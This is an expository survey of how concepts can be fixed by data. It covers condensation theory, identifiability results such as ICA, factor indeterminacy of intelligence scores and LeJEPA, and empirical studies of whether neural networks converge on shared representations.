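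The sketch has a flaw that doesn't affect the version based on probabilities. Suppose 70% of a long series of random bits are ones. Each bit has an entropy of about 0.881 bits, so 1,000 of them should take about 881 bits to encode. But a separate string for each bit must be at least one bit long, so the strings take at least 1,000 bits in total. Recording the 70% figure can't reduce that minimum, so there is no benefit to including the concept of bias in the program.

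Storing several bits together restores the saving. The best code for a pair takes 1.81 bits on average instead of 2, but someone who asks about only one bit of the pair now has to fetch 1.81 bits instead of 1.

Demski suggests giving each symbol its own length, much as some letters take longer to write than others. A symbol for an event with probability p would be log2(1/p) bits long. With three equally likely kinds of weather, each day's symbol would be 1.58 bits long, and the record could keep one symbol per day. Gillen describes an approach by Eisenstat in which the widest latent supplies a probability distribution over the others, which sets their lengths in the same way. Gillen finds this cleaner in theory but harder to apply to examples, and notes that most useful concepts contain much more than one bit anyway.

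### Almost perfect condensation

In 2026 Eisenstat began to publish a survey of open problems. Many of them concern what to assume about a latent variable model. If the assumptions are too strict, no interesting data satisfy them, and if they are too loose, two good models can have unrelated concepts. His main candidate is "almost perfect condensation", which requires three things for some chosen numbers m, k and ε:

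- Size: at most m of the latents carry any information.
- Reconstruction: any set of observables that includes more than k from a latent's scope determines that latent to within ε bits.
- Independence: take any two collections of latents, each of which includes every wider latent above its members. Given the latents that belong to both collections, the two share at most ε bits.

The second condition is much more realistic than requiring every observable to reveal the latent, a requirement that even individual rolls of a die don't meet. Another researcher later showed that a low conditioned score implies the reconstruction and independence conditions. The converse holds only with a stronger reconstruction condition and an error that grows with the number of latents.

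Eisenstat also defines latents as well separated if, for any two different scopes, at least one includes more than k observables that the other lacks, with an exception for scopes of a single observable. Suppose two people both have almost perfect condensations of the same data. He expects three levels of agreement, and gives the ideas behind the proofs without writing them out in full:

| Whose latents are well separated | How the concepts correspond |
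|---|---|
| Both people's | One to one |
| Only Bob's | Alice's concepts form groups, and each group matches one of Bob's concepts |
| Neither person's | A small number of one person's concepts determine each concept of the other's |

Eisenstat's worked example is a collection of dice with different biases, in which each observation is the sum of two rolls from two different dice. Each die's bias is a shared latent, and its scope is the set of observations that include a roll of that die. With enough observations, spread evenly over the dice, the model satisfies the definition. Eisenstat considers the example somewhat artificial and would like more natural ones.

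Well-separated latents that also satisfy the reconstruction condition are hard to find, as a picture of a tree shows. Suppose one latent describes the tree's overall shape and another describes a large branch. The first latent's scope contains the second's, so the two are well separated only if more than k pixels show the tree but not the branch. The reconstruction condition then requires those pixels to reveal the tree's overall shape, which they don't, because the branch is large. No value of k therefore satisfies both conditions. A twig doesn't cause this problem, because the rest of the tree is enough to reveal the overall shape.

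The number of observables is also a crude measure of how much they reveal. A hundred neighbouring pixels reveal less about the tree's outline than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat considers replacing the count with a condition on distance, such as requiring every pixel in the scope to be near one that the observer has seen. This again raises the question of who chooses the distance measure, and he would prefer the data to determine the right choice.

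### Random walks and magnets

Eisenstat suggests two test cases in which concepts have no natural boundaries. One is a random walk in which a walker moves one step left or right with equal probability at each of 1,000 ticks. The observables are the walker's positions. Alice can treat the position at tick 500 as a concept whose scope is the whole walk. Given that position, the earlier positions are independent of the later ones, so she can divide each half at its own midpoint and continue until the pieces are very short. Bob can do the same but make his first split at tick 480.

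Both models satisfy the independence condition exactly, and nothing about the walk favours one over the other. But their concepts don't match one to one. The position at tick 500 has an entropy of about 5.5 bits, and knowing the position at tick 480 reduces this to about 3.2 bits. If Bob also has a latent for the position at tick 510, about 2.4 bits remain. A few of Bob's concepts therefore come close to determining one of Alice's. Eisenstat asks whether any stronger agreement is possible and whether this pattern extends to other kinds of model.

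The other test case is the Ising model of magnetism, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. They point in nearly random directions when the grid is hot, and most point the same way when it is cold. At the critical temperature in between, large regions of one direction contain islands of the other, which contain smaller islands, and so on at every size. This range of sizes has no gap at which to separate one concept from the next.

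Physicists deal with this by renormalization, which repeatedly replaces blocks of magnets with variables that summarise them. Different schemes use different summaries but give the same large-scale behaviour. Eisenstat wants to know whether his agreement theorem can explain how the variables in two such schemes are related. A good answer would matter beyond magnets, since clouds, coastlines and many other things also have structure at every size.

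### Computation, retrieval and the choice of questions

Demski admires the theory but doubts that it is a good model of thinking, partly because it ignores how much computation is needed. A notebook that would take a clerk a thousand years to decode scores as well as one the clerk can read at a glance, so the encrypted message problem applies to condensation too. Finding a good condensation could also be very hard. Twenty observables have more than a million possible scopes, and the theory includes no method for choosing among them, although one researcher has tried computing the score for features of small language models.

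Demski also finds the retrieval rule artificial. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching everything with a matching tag, and he sees little justification for these assumptions beyond the theorems they make possible. A request for the capitals of France and Germany could just as well count as one question. It would be more natural for a general notebook to contain instructions for deciding what to fetch next. But if clerks may fetch whatever they like, the most efficient system stores a separate, fully compressed answer to every possible request. For the three words, that means seven answers totaling 19 bits, and none of the answers needs a concept of topic.

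Penalizing storage would discourage this, since the topic and the three private bits take up only 4 bits. Demski suggests studying the trade-off between storage and retrieval. The best system is one compressed file if only storage matters, and a separate answer for each request if only retrieval matters. Shared concepts might appear between these extremes, but the result would depend on how the two are weighted, just as results in the information bottleneck depend on the trade-off parameter β.

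A more basic limitation is that someone has to choose the given variables. The three words contain 4 bits in total, and another person could describe the same data using four variables, the topic and the three private bits. These are independent, so storing them separately is as compact as possible. The topic, a wide concept for the first person, is an isolated fact for the second. According to Demski, Eisenstat avoids calling his variables observations because dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. The agreement theorem therefore applies to people who already share some variables, such as the readings of particular scientific instruments, and extends their agreement to more abstract concepts.

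Demski reports that Eisenstat regards Wentworth's theory as too objective, and hopes to explain what agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. But once the given variables are fixed and a perfect condensation exists, Eisenstat's mathematics allows only one right set of concepts, up to differences in how each level of detail is expressed.

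## Identifiability: when data fix the latent variables

The theories of natural latents and condensation put conditions on a latent and then work out what other people's models must contain. Statisticians usually start from the other end. They decide in advance which models anyone may use, and ask whether the data still leave a choice among them. A class of models is identifiable if no two of its members give the same distribution of observables. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, write this as

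P(x; θ1) = P(x; θ2) for every x implies θ1 = θ2,

where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in a model. A coin with an unknown probability of heads passes this test, because enough flips reveal the probability. Now suppose a computer produces the flips by drawing a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no number of flips can tell the two apart.

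Latents don't need to be strictly unique, because reordering them or changing their units does no harm. Most theorems therefore show only that the latents of any two models in the class differ by changes of some permitted kind. The more changes a theorem permits, the less agreement it guarantees.

The theorem about translating between Alice and Bob restricts Alice's latent but lets Bob use any mediator. An identifiability theorem restricts both of them to one class of models, and its guarantee doesn't extend to a mind whose model lies outside that class. For the die, a class containing only models with a fixed bias would exclude Bob's urn. But identifiability can cover latents that aren't natural. If two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone picks up both voices. Neither recording alone reveals either voice, so the redundancy condition fails, but under suitable assumptions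 the two recordings together determine both voices.

### Rotating two abilities

The oldest failure of identifiability comes from the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Suppose Alice explains people's test scores by two independent abilities, verbal (v) and numerical (m), each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Bob uses two other latents, overall ability and a leaning towards words:

overall = (v + m)/√2, leaning = (v − m)/√2.

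Bob's latents are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. If Alice models a test of word problems as 0.6 v + 0.8 m, Bob models the same test as 0.99 × overall − 0.14 × leaning. He can rewrite every other test in the same way, so no set of scores can distinguish the two models.

Bob has rotated the v and m axes by 45 degrees. Any other angle would work too, because the density of two such Gaussians depends only on the distance from the centre. Counting unknowns also shows that the data can't determine the loadings (the weights of each latent in each test). Two tests and two latents have four loadings, but Gaussian scores with known averages give only three numbers, two variances and a covariance.

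Other distributions break the symmetry. If v and m are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, people fill a square on the graph. The square becomes a diamond in Bob's coordinates, and anyone with the highest overall ability must have a leaning of zero. His latents are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, so his model makes false predictions.

The same argument works for any smooth densities. Let the axes turn by an angle t, and suppose the latents are independent both before and after. The logarithm of a density of independent variables is a sum of separate terms, one for each variable, so its mixed second derivative is zero. In the turned coordinates this requires

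sin t × cos t × [L1″(s1) − L2″(s2)] = 0,

where L1 and L2 are the log densities of the original latents s1 and s2. Either t is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the latents or flips their signs, or the two second derivatives are always equal. Since s1 and s2 vary independently, the derivatives can always be equal only if both are the same constant, and a log density with a constant second derivative is Gaussian. One non-Gaussian latent out of two is therefore enough to fix the axes.

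Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this result to separate mixed signals such as the voices in the room. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves, so one way to separate them is to search for the combinations of recordings that are furthest from Gaussian.

### When the mixing is nonlinear

The voices add up in the air, but for most concepts the latents produce the observables through a complicated nonlinear function. A camera image, for example, isn't the sum of an object's position and its colour. When the function is nonlinear, ICA fails again, whatever the distributions of the latents.

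Independence alone does not determine the latent variables. For example, we can replace a person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together determine the original weight. But we could also keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight, or start from the ratio of the two. Each choice gives two independent latents that fit the data perfectly. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes this result as absurd, because any observed variable could then count as a hidden component.

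Georges Darmois published this construction in 1952. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that an unrestricted mixing function always allows infinitely many solutions. Requiring non-Gaussian latents no longer helps, because a further stretch can give each latent any distribution.

The construction uses each observation in isolation, and most repairs add information about how observations are related, such as their timing. If two hidden processes are independent, the present value of one is also independent of the other's past values. A fake component built from percentiles at a single moment will usually violate some of these extra independence conditions. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that these conditions are enough to recover the latents, up to their order and a stretching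 of each one's scale, if each latent depends on its own past strongly enough and in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way.

### Comparing kinds of animal

Labelled classes are another source of information. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, start from the idea that children learn concepts by comparing kinds of thing. In their model, each class affects some of the latents and not others, and an unknown smooth function turns the latents into pixels. For example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but sharks are predators with sleek bodies and turtles have shells. Comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts, but not from each other.

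To separate every concept, the classes must meet a condition that Zheng and colleagues call structural diversity. Each concept must be present in some class and absent from a set of other classes that together have every other concept. Adding antelopes (sleek), bears (predators) and tortoises (shells) would be enough here. Sharks, for example, are predators, while turtles and antelopes are not but together have the other three concepts. Any model that fits the data then has the same concepts as the true model, up to their order and a reversible change of scale for each, provided it uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true model does. Lat
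ent variables that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, can be recovered only as a block.

This is attractive because it places almost no restriction on what the concepts are or how they produce an image. But someone has to sort the animals into classes first, and the latents must be independent within each class, which is the mediation condition with the class as the mediator. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wings and feathers become independent once one knows that the animal is a bird. Such independence is doubtful for features such as length and weight, which vary together within almost any species. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that if every breed of dog had the same overlapping features, such as barking and fur, nobody could separate the breeds' concepts without further assumptions.

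In their experiments on simulated data, the recovered latents matched the true ones better when the data met the conditions. For photographs of clothes, changing one latent altered a pullover's sleeves and changing another altered its shoulders. Nobody knows the true latents of a photograph, so that evidence depends on how people interpret the pictures. Some latents for human faces stayed mixed together.

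### Filtering for redness

A more modest aim is to recover only a few chosen concepts. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) treats a concept as a direction in the space of latents. For example, all the pictures with the same amount of redness lie on one flat slice of that space. The learner receives a large base collection of pictures and several smaller ones, each filtered for a concept.

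For a single concept the argument is short. Let t be the redness of a picture. Someone filters for a target redness b, imperfectly, so that the chance of keeping a picture falls off as a bell curve of width σ around the target. The filtered and base distributions then satisfy

log p(filtered) − log p(base) = −(t − b)²/(2σ²) + constant.

The unknown distribution of the base pictures has cancelled out. Alice and Bob can both estimate the left-hand side from the pictures, so they have to agree about the right. One filtered collection reveals only how far t is from b, without showing whether a picture is too red or not red enough. Filtering again with another target b′ and subtracting leaves

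(b − b′) × t/σ² + constant,

which is a straight-line function of redness. Alice's measure of redness and Bob's can therefore differ only in their zero point, unit and sign.

For n concepts, n + 2 collections are typically enough, including the base collection. With 5 concepts of interest among 1,000 latents, that means 7 collections, while earlier methods that recover every latent would need about 1,000. The learner doesn't have to know which concepts each filter used. But the person who filters for redness must already be able to recognise it, so the theorem explains how a pupil learns a concept from a teacher better than it explains how two strangers arrive at it separately.

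Many identifiability proofs rely on logarithms of ratios like these, as *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows. In this framework, a condition (a filter, a class or an experimental intervention) changes the distribution of some hidden concepts, and the concepts produce the observations. Suppose two models give the same distribution of observations under every condition tried so far, and the mapping from concepts to observations meets some technical requirements. Then there is a reversible translation τ from one model's concepts to the other's, and it must preserve the log ratio between any two of those conditions. To prove identifiability, one then shows that only harmless translations preserve these log ratios.

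The framework also shows what happens when there are too few conditions. Suppose there are three concepts, and each condition multiplies their density by the exponential of a weighted sum of them. If the differences between the weights point in three independent directions, τ must be affine, so it can only shift, stretch, rotate or shear the concepts. If they point in only two, the two models agree up to an affine map on the part of the concepts that the conditions vary, but τ may distort the rest in almost any way.

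Agreement about past conditions doesn't guarantee agreement about new ones either, unless something connects the two. Yi and colleagues prove that agreement can extend to new combinations of on-off conditions. Suppose 20 switches affect the log density of the concepts only singly and in pairs. Then two models that agree on the 211 settings with at most two switches on must agree on all 1,048,576 settings.

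### Learning from pairs of views

Each of these repairs needs labels, filters or known conditions. A result about LeJEPA, a method for training neural networks, uses only pairs of related observations, such as successive frames of a video. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar internal representations to two views of the same scene. It also requires the representations to have a Gaussian distribution over the whole dataset, which prevents the network from giving every scene the same representation. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved the following theorem in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026).

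Let the world have n independent latents z, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the second view of a scene have latents

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise of the same kind. Let h(z) be the network's representation of a scene with latents z, and suppose that h(z) also consists of n independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Then the average squared distance between the representations of the two views is at least 2(1 − ρ)n, and it equals this minimum exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

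The proof splits each output of the network into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Across the two views, the linear parts have correlation ρ, the quadratic parts ρ² and the cubic parts ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the outputs for the two views less alike, so the best network is linear. Its outputs must also be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which determines the network up to a rotation.

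Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse, that among worlds with independent latents, additive noise and the same distribution for both views, only Gaussian latents guarantee recovery by a linear map. ICA, in contrast, fails when the latents are Gaussian. The two results are compatible because ICA finds the individual axes, while the new theorem rules out nonlinear distortion but leaves the rotation undetermined. Alice's latents could still be verbal and numerical ability while Bob's are overall ability and leaning.

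Two people in that position share a space of concepts but no single concept in it. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) similarly concludes, for a model of learning from several tasks, that the data determine a subspace but not its axes. *DSReg* (2026) aims to go further than LeJEPA and recover the individual latent variables up to order and sign.

### A teacup on video

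The theorem's assumptions are easy to check against a film of someone drinking tea. The latent variables might include the cup's position, the angle of its handle, how full it is and the brightness of the room.

Fullness has a lowest and a highest value, and the handle's angle repeats after a full turn, so neither is Gaussian. Assuming Gaussian latents also excludes every latent that sorts things into kinds, such as "teacup", "tree" or "dog", because an object either is a teacup or isn't. The latents aren't independent either, because a cup near someone's mouth is more likely to be tilted. And if the handle is behind the cup, the picture doesn't contain its angle, so no network could recover it from that frame.

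The single value of ρ is also a strong assumption. Suppose brightness has a correlation of 0.99 from one frame to the next, while the position of the moving cup has a correlation of only 0.5. The quadratic part of brightness then has a correlation of 0.98. If a network has two outputs, and training requires only that they be uncorrelated with equal variance, the network scores better by encoding brightness twice, once directly and once squared, than by encoding brightness and the cup's position.

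Klindt and colleagues tested a milder failure with a simulated robot arm that has two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, with ρ at 0.9 or above, a linear function of the true angles accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's representation. When the angles came from an arm pursuing goals, the figure never exceeded 50%. At one spacing between frames, a linear function of the representation still recovered about 80% of the variation in each angle, so the representation still contained much of the information about them. Several assumptions failed at once in this test, so it doesn't show which matters most. In simulations that met the assumptions, recovery was nearly perfect with up to 1,024 latents, and a later version of the paper reports tests with 4,096.

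An approximate version of the theorem covers a network that falls slightly short of the optimum, but it still assumes Gaussian latents. Klindt and colleagues concede that observations alone cannot show whether the world's latents are Gaussian, and add that the same is true of ICA's opposite assumption. Quine's problem therefore still applies to the choice of model class. The data determine the latents once both parties accept a class, but may not determine which class to accept.

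### What intelligence scores leave open

Even complete knowledge of the right model may not be enough to recover the values of the latent variables. In the examples without noise, someone who knows how the latents produce the observables can work backwards from the observables to the latents. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that this is impossible once there is noise. Psychologists have argued about the consequences for almost a century, mostly in connection with intelligence.

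Charles Spearman proposed that scores on different mental tests are correlated because they all depend on one general factor, g. Each score is a multiple of g plus a part specific to that test:

score i = λi × g + ei.

Suppose everyone knows every loading λi and the variance of every specific part exactly. With one factor there are no axes to rotate. In a review of Spearman's 1927 book, Edwin Wilson pointed out that many different variables could nevertheless serve as g. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, explains how to construct them. Let ĝ be the best estimate of g from the scores, and let r be its correlation with g. Give each person a random number s, with variance 1, that has nothing to do with the tests. Then define

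g′ = ĝ + √(1 − r²) × s and g″ = ĝ − √(1 − r²) × s.

Both satisfy every assumption the model makes about g, including its relation to every test. Their correlation is 2r² − 1. If r is 0.71, this correlation is about zero, so two people could agree on the whole model and still rank the same group by intelligence in unrelated orders.

More tests reduce the problem. The table assumes that every test has a loading of 0.6.

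| Number of tests | Correlation of the best estimate with g | Lowest correlation between two versions of g |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

In the language of natural latents, g mediates between the tests, and s is private noise of the kind that the stochastic definition allows. As the number of tests grows, s makes up less of g. Peeters proves that the different versions of g become indistinguishable in the limit, as long as the new tests keep following the same model and their loadings don't shrink toward zero. Real tests may not meet these conditions, since a hundred of them would probably include groups that share something else, such as a reliance on vocabulary.

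In the 1980s the statistician David Bartholomew argued that there was no special puzzle here. The scores leave some uncertainty about a person's g, as any measurement does, and researchers should report how much. Peeters agrees that they should report it but thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because the most plausible estimate, ĝ, lacks properties the model requires of g. For example, its variance is too small. Bartholomew's answer seems adequate if something outside the tests, perhaps a property of the brain, determines what a person's g is. If g is only whatever fits the model, nothing makes one version the right one, so there is no true value to be uncertain about.

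Peeters expects the difficulty to be worse for more abstract latents. Psychologists often place g above a few broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, which in turn explain the individual tests. These few abilities then take the place of the tests in determining g. If there are four, each with a loading of 0.8, two versions of g could correlate as low as 0.75, even with perfect measurements of all four abilities.

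## Whether trained networks form the same concepts

Neural networks allow a more direct test of these theories than people do, because researchers can record every number a network computes and can train it again from a different starting point. The best evidence that two networks with different designs, training data, or initial random numbers share a concept would be a pair of latents, one in each network, where knowing either one leaves few bits of uncertainty about the other.

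Measuring this directly is hard because it requires finding the latents and then estimating probabilities for thousands of numbers at once. So researchers mostly use three simpler measures, each of which can give misleading results.

### Neighbours, maps and matched features

A network converts each input into a list of numbers, its representation, which works like a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The first measure compares which inputs are close together. Give the same 1,000 pictures to two networks, list the ten nearest pictures to each one in both networks, and count the pictures that appear on both lists. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

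score = (1/n) Σ (number of neighbours that picture i has in both networks) / k,

where n is the number of pictures and k is the number of neighbours on each list. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1), or 0.01 here.

Two models can get a perfect score even when their individual latents don't match. In the example of verbal and numerical ability, Bob's latents are a rotation of Alice's. Rotation preserves distances, so everyone has the same neighbours in both models and the score is 1. Yet the correlation between any one of Alice's latents and any one of Bob's has a magnitude of only 0.71.

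A low score doesn't show that the information differs, either. Suppose two networks both record the exact height and colour of every plant in the field of tulips and sunflowers, but one multiplies height by 100 and the other multiplies colour by 100. Each representation can be calculated from the other, but a plant's neighbours are plants of the same height in the first network and plants of the same colour in the second. The two lists of neighbours would overlap only about twice as much as chance, because both contain only plants of the same species.

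The second measure, a learned map, handles this case. Researchers train a function to convert one network's representations into the other's, then test it on new inputs. If a simple map that only stretches and rotates succeeds, the two networks hold similar information in a similar form. Success with a very flexible map is weaker evidence, because such a map could recover almost any concept from a raw copy of the picture, even if the first network doesn't use it.

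The third measure compares concepts one at a time. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers look for a close match to each feature in another network's list. This measure comes closest to testing whether two networks share the concept "tree", but it can miss a concept that is a single feature in one list and is split across several in the other.

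### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim of convergence is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different data and training goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects; pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows.

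Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks. Those that did well on many tasks shared more neighbours with one another than weak networks did. In a second experiment, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the captions to language models that had learned only from text. They then checked whether pictures that were neighbours in a vision network had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The neighbours matched more often for language models that were better at predicting text.

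Even so, the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, a score of 0.16 means that an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours were shared, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 reflected noise or major differences.

They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved a result about an idealised world in which every picture and every caption corresponds to exactly one event. Some networks learn by judging which observations tend to occur close together. In the ideal case, the similarity that such a network assigns to a and b is, up to a constant,

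log [P(a | b) / P(a)].

If thunder is eight times as likely near lightning as at other times, for example, their similarity is log2 8, or 3 bits. The formula depends only on how often events occur together, so pictures and captions give the same similarities if each caption fits only one picture. Real captions don't meet this assumption, since "a dog on a beach" fits many pictures. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, the scores rose, as the argument predicts.

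### Correcting the measures

Large networks can score higher on measures of similarity than small ones even when they are no more alike, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). One cause is width. Measures that compare all the similarities in two networks at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give positive scores even to unrelated random numbers, and these scores grow with the number of dimensions. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers that could match well by chance.

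To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, then recalculated the best score. They repeated this many times and set the new zero at the level that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. If that level is 0.2, a raw score of 0.3 becomes (0.3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.125.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

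However, the correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the new zero depends on the layers with the highest chance score, which needn't be the layers that match best. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though the family had only three sizes, too few for a reliable trend. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend in CKA kept its direction after correction in all four families they tested. They therefore regard convergence on large-scale structure as an open question.

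They also found that a minor data-preparation step can matter as much as the choice of measure. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme values in the representations. For the middle layers of one model family, removing the cap reversed the trend with network size, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour agreement. A trend that depends on the cap is weak evidence about whether larger networks share more concepts.

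### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

A larger problem for the original result is the small number of pictures. In a collection of 1,024, the nearest picture to a red sports car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pairs. With more to choose from, the vision network could find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. Both are sensible neighbours, but they don't match. With ten neighbours per item, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

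Pairs of language models, and pairs of vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. So networks agree on fine distinctions much better when they receive the same kind of input than when they receive different kinds. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, whatever its size, agreement between pictures and captions remained stable. But 1% of 15 million pictures is 150,000, which is closer to a broad category than to a set of near-identical cars.

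Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. As the collections grew, agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell more slowly between vision models, and hardly at all between language models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale of the test. On this reading, 0.135 and 0.008 measure agreement between the same two networks at different scales.

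The trend with ability also looks weaker in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and compared the strongest recent ones with the line that fitted the 2024 models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, extending the line was less accurate than assuming every new model had the average score. On two older tests of language modelling and common sense, the trend partly continued.

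Longer captions could in principle close the gap by giving the language model more information about the picture. On a standard collection of labelled photographs, agreement rose with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then stalled. On a measure that ranks all pairs of photographs by similarity, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. However, when they ranked only photographs within the same category, agreement reached 77–85% of the corresponding level for vision models, which fits this conclusion less well.

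### Which things are related, and how far apart they are

The retests led to different conclusions about how much structure networks share beyond nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, which connect every item using the shortest possible total length of links. Agreement about the links generally grew with model size, so the paper argued that convergence extends to global structure. But such a tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues calculated that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so most of this evidence repeats the neighbour test with k = 1.

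You and colleagues also tested whether distances agree. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(d1/d2)| / τ),

where d1 and d2 are its lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and τ sets the tolerance. For neighbour agreement, 85.6% of the score survived when τ was 1, 39.2% when it was 0.1 and 5.8% when it was 0.01. The last figure sounds like almost total disagreement, but at that tolerance a 5% difference in length removes more than 99% of a link's weight. All three figures are roughly what one would expect if the lengths differed by between 15% and 20% on average. A stronger reason to doubt that distances converge is that the growth in agreement with model size faded as the tolerance became stricter.

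*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, its activity doesn't settle whether it represents "horse" or "horse, or cow in the dark". Comparing it with a second network that has the same responses would give a perfect score without settling the question. Scores based on which responses occur together can therefore support the claim that two networks sort inputs alike, but they can't determine which concepts either network has.

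### Translation without a dictionary

The theorem about Alice and Bob guarantees a translation but doesn't supply it. Researchers have, however, found working translations between text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 768 of them in many models, that represents the meaning of a text. Two models usually give the same sentence completely different lists. The conversion is easy to learn from a set of sentences embedded by both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned it without any pairs of embeddings of the same sentence.

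Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different texts. It trains a pair of translators to meet several requirements at once:

- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding there and back should return the original.
- Texts that were similar before translation should still be similar afterwards.

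Jha and colleagues tested the result by translating the embedding of a new text and checking whether the closest of up to 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same text. The table covers pairs of models with different underlying networks.

| Test | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|
| Texts like those used in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions | 0–72% |

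The first row is strong evidence that these models arrange texts in similar ways. Without that similarity, no method could find the right conversion from unpaired data. The later rows show that the conversion can fail on unfamiliar material. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Even translations that were close enough to identify the right text were imperfect. A typical cosine similarity of 0.8 between the translated and real embeddings leaves about 36% of the squared length of each unexplained.

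The conversion is simple. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) groups each model's embeddings into clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities between them. If one model has a cluster for football that lies near tennis and far from tax law, the other model should have a cluster in the same relative position. These rough pairs are enough to estimate a rotation, which the method then refines. mini-vec2vec matched or outperformed vec2vec with 60,000 texts instead of 2 million.

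Since a rotation preserves distances, this suggests that distances, as well as neighbours, are at least approximately the same across text models. This doesn't conflict with the results of Gröger and colleagues, who compared language models with vision models. It also doesn't show that text models have the same individual concepts, since a rotation can mix them.

### Features that change with the seed

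Studies that match individual features have found less agreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features in each autoencoder appeared under different seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models and several autoencoder designs. An older design was more stable than TopK, the most advanced type at the time.

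This result is more about the autoencoders than the networks, because both autoencoders were applied to the same model, so the differences can't come from the model having different concepts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the model's activity, not a complete list of what it "truly" uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also makes the point that reconstructing this activity well doesn't guarantee a unique list of features.

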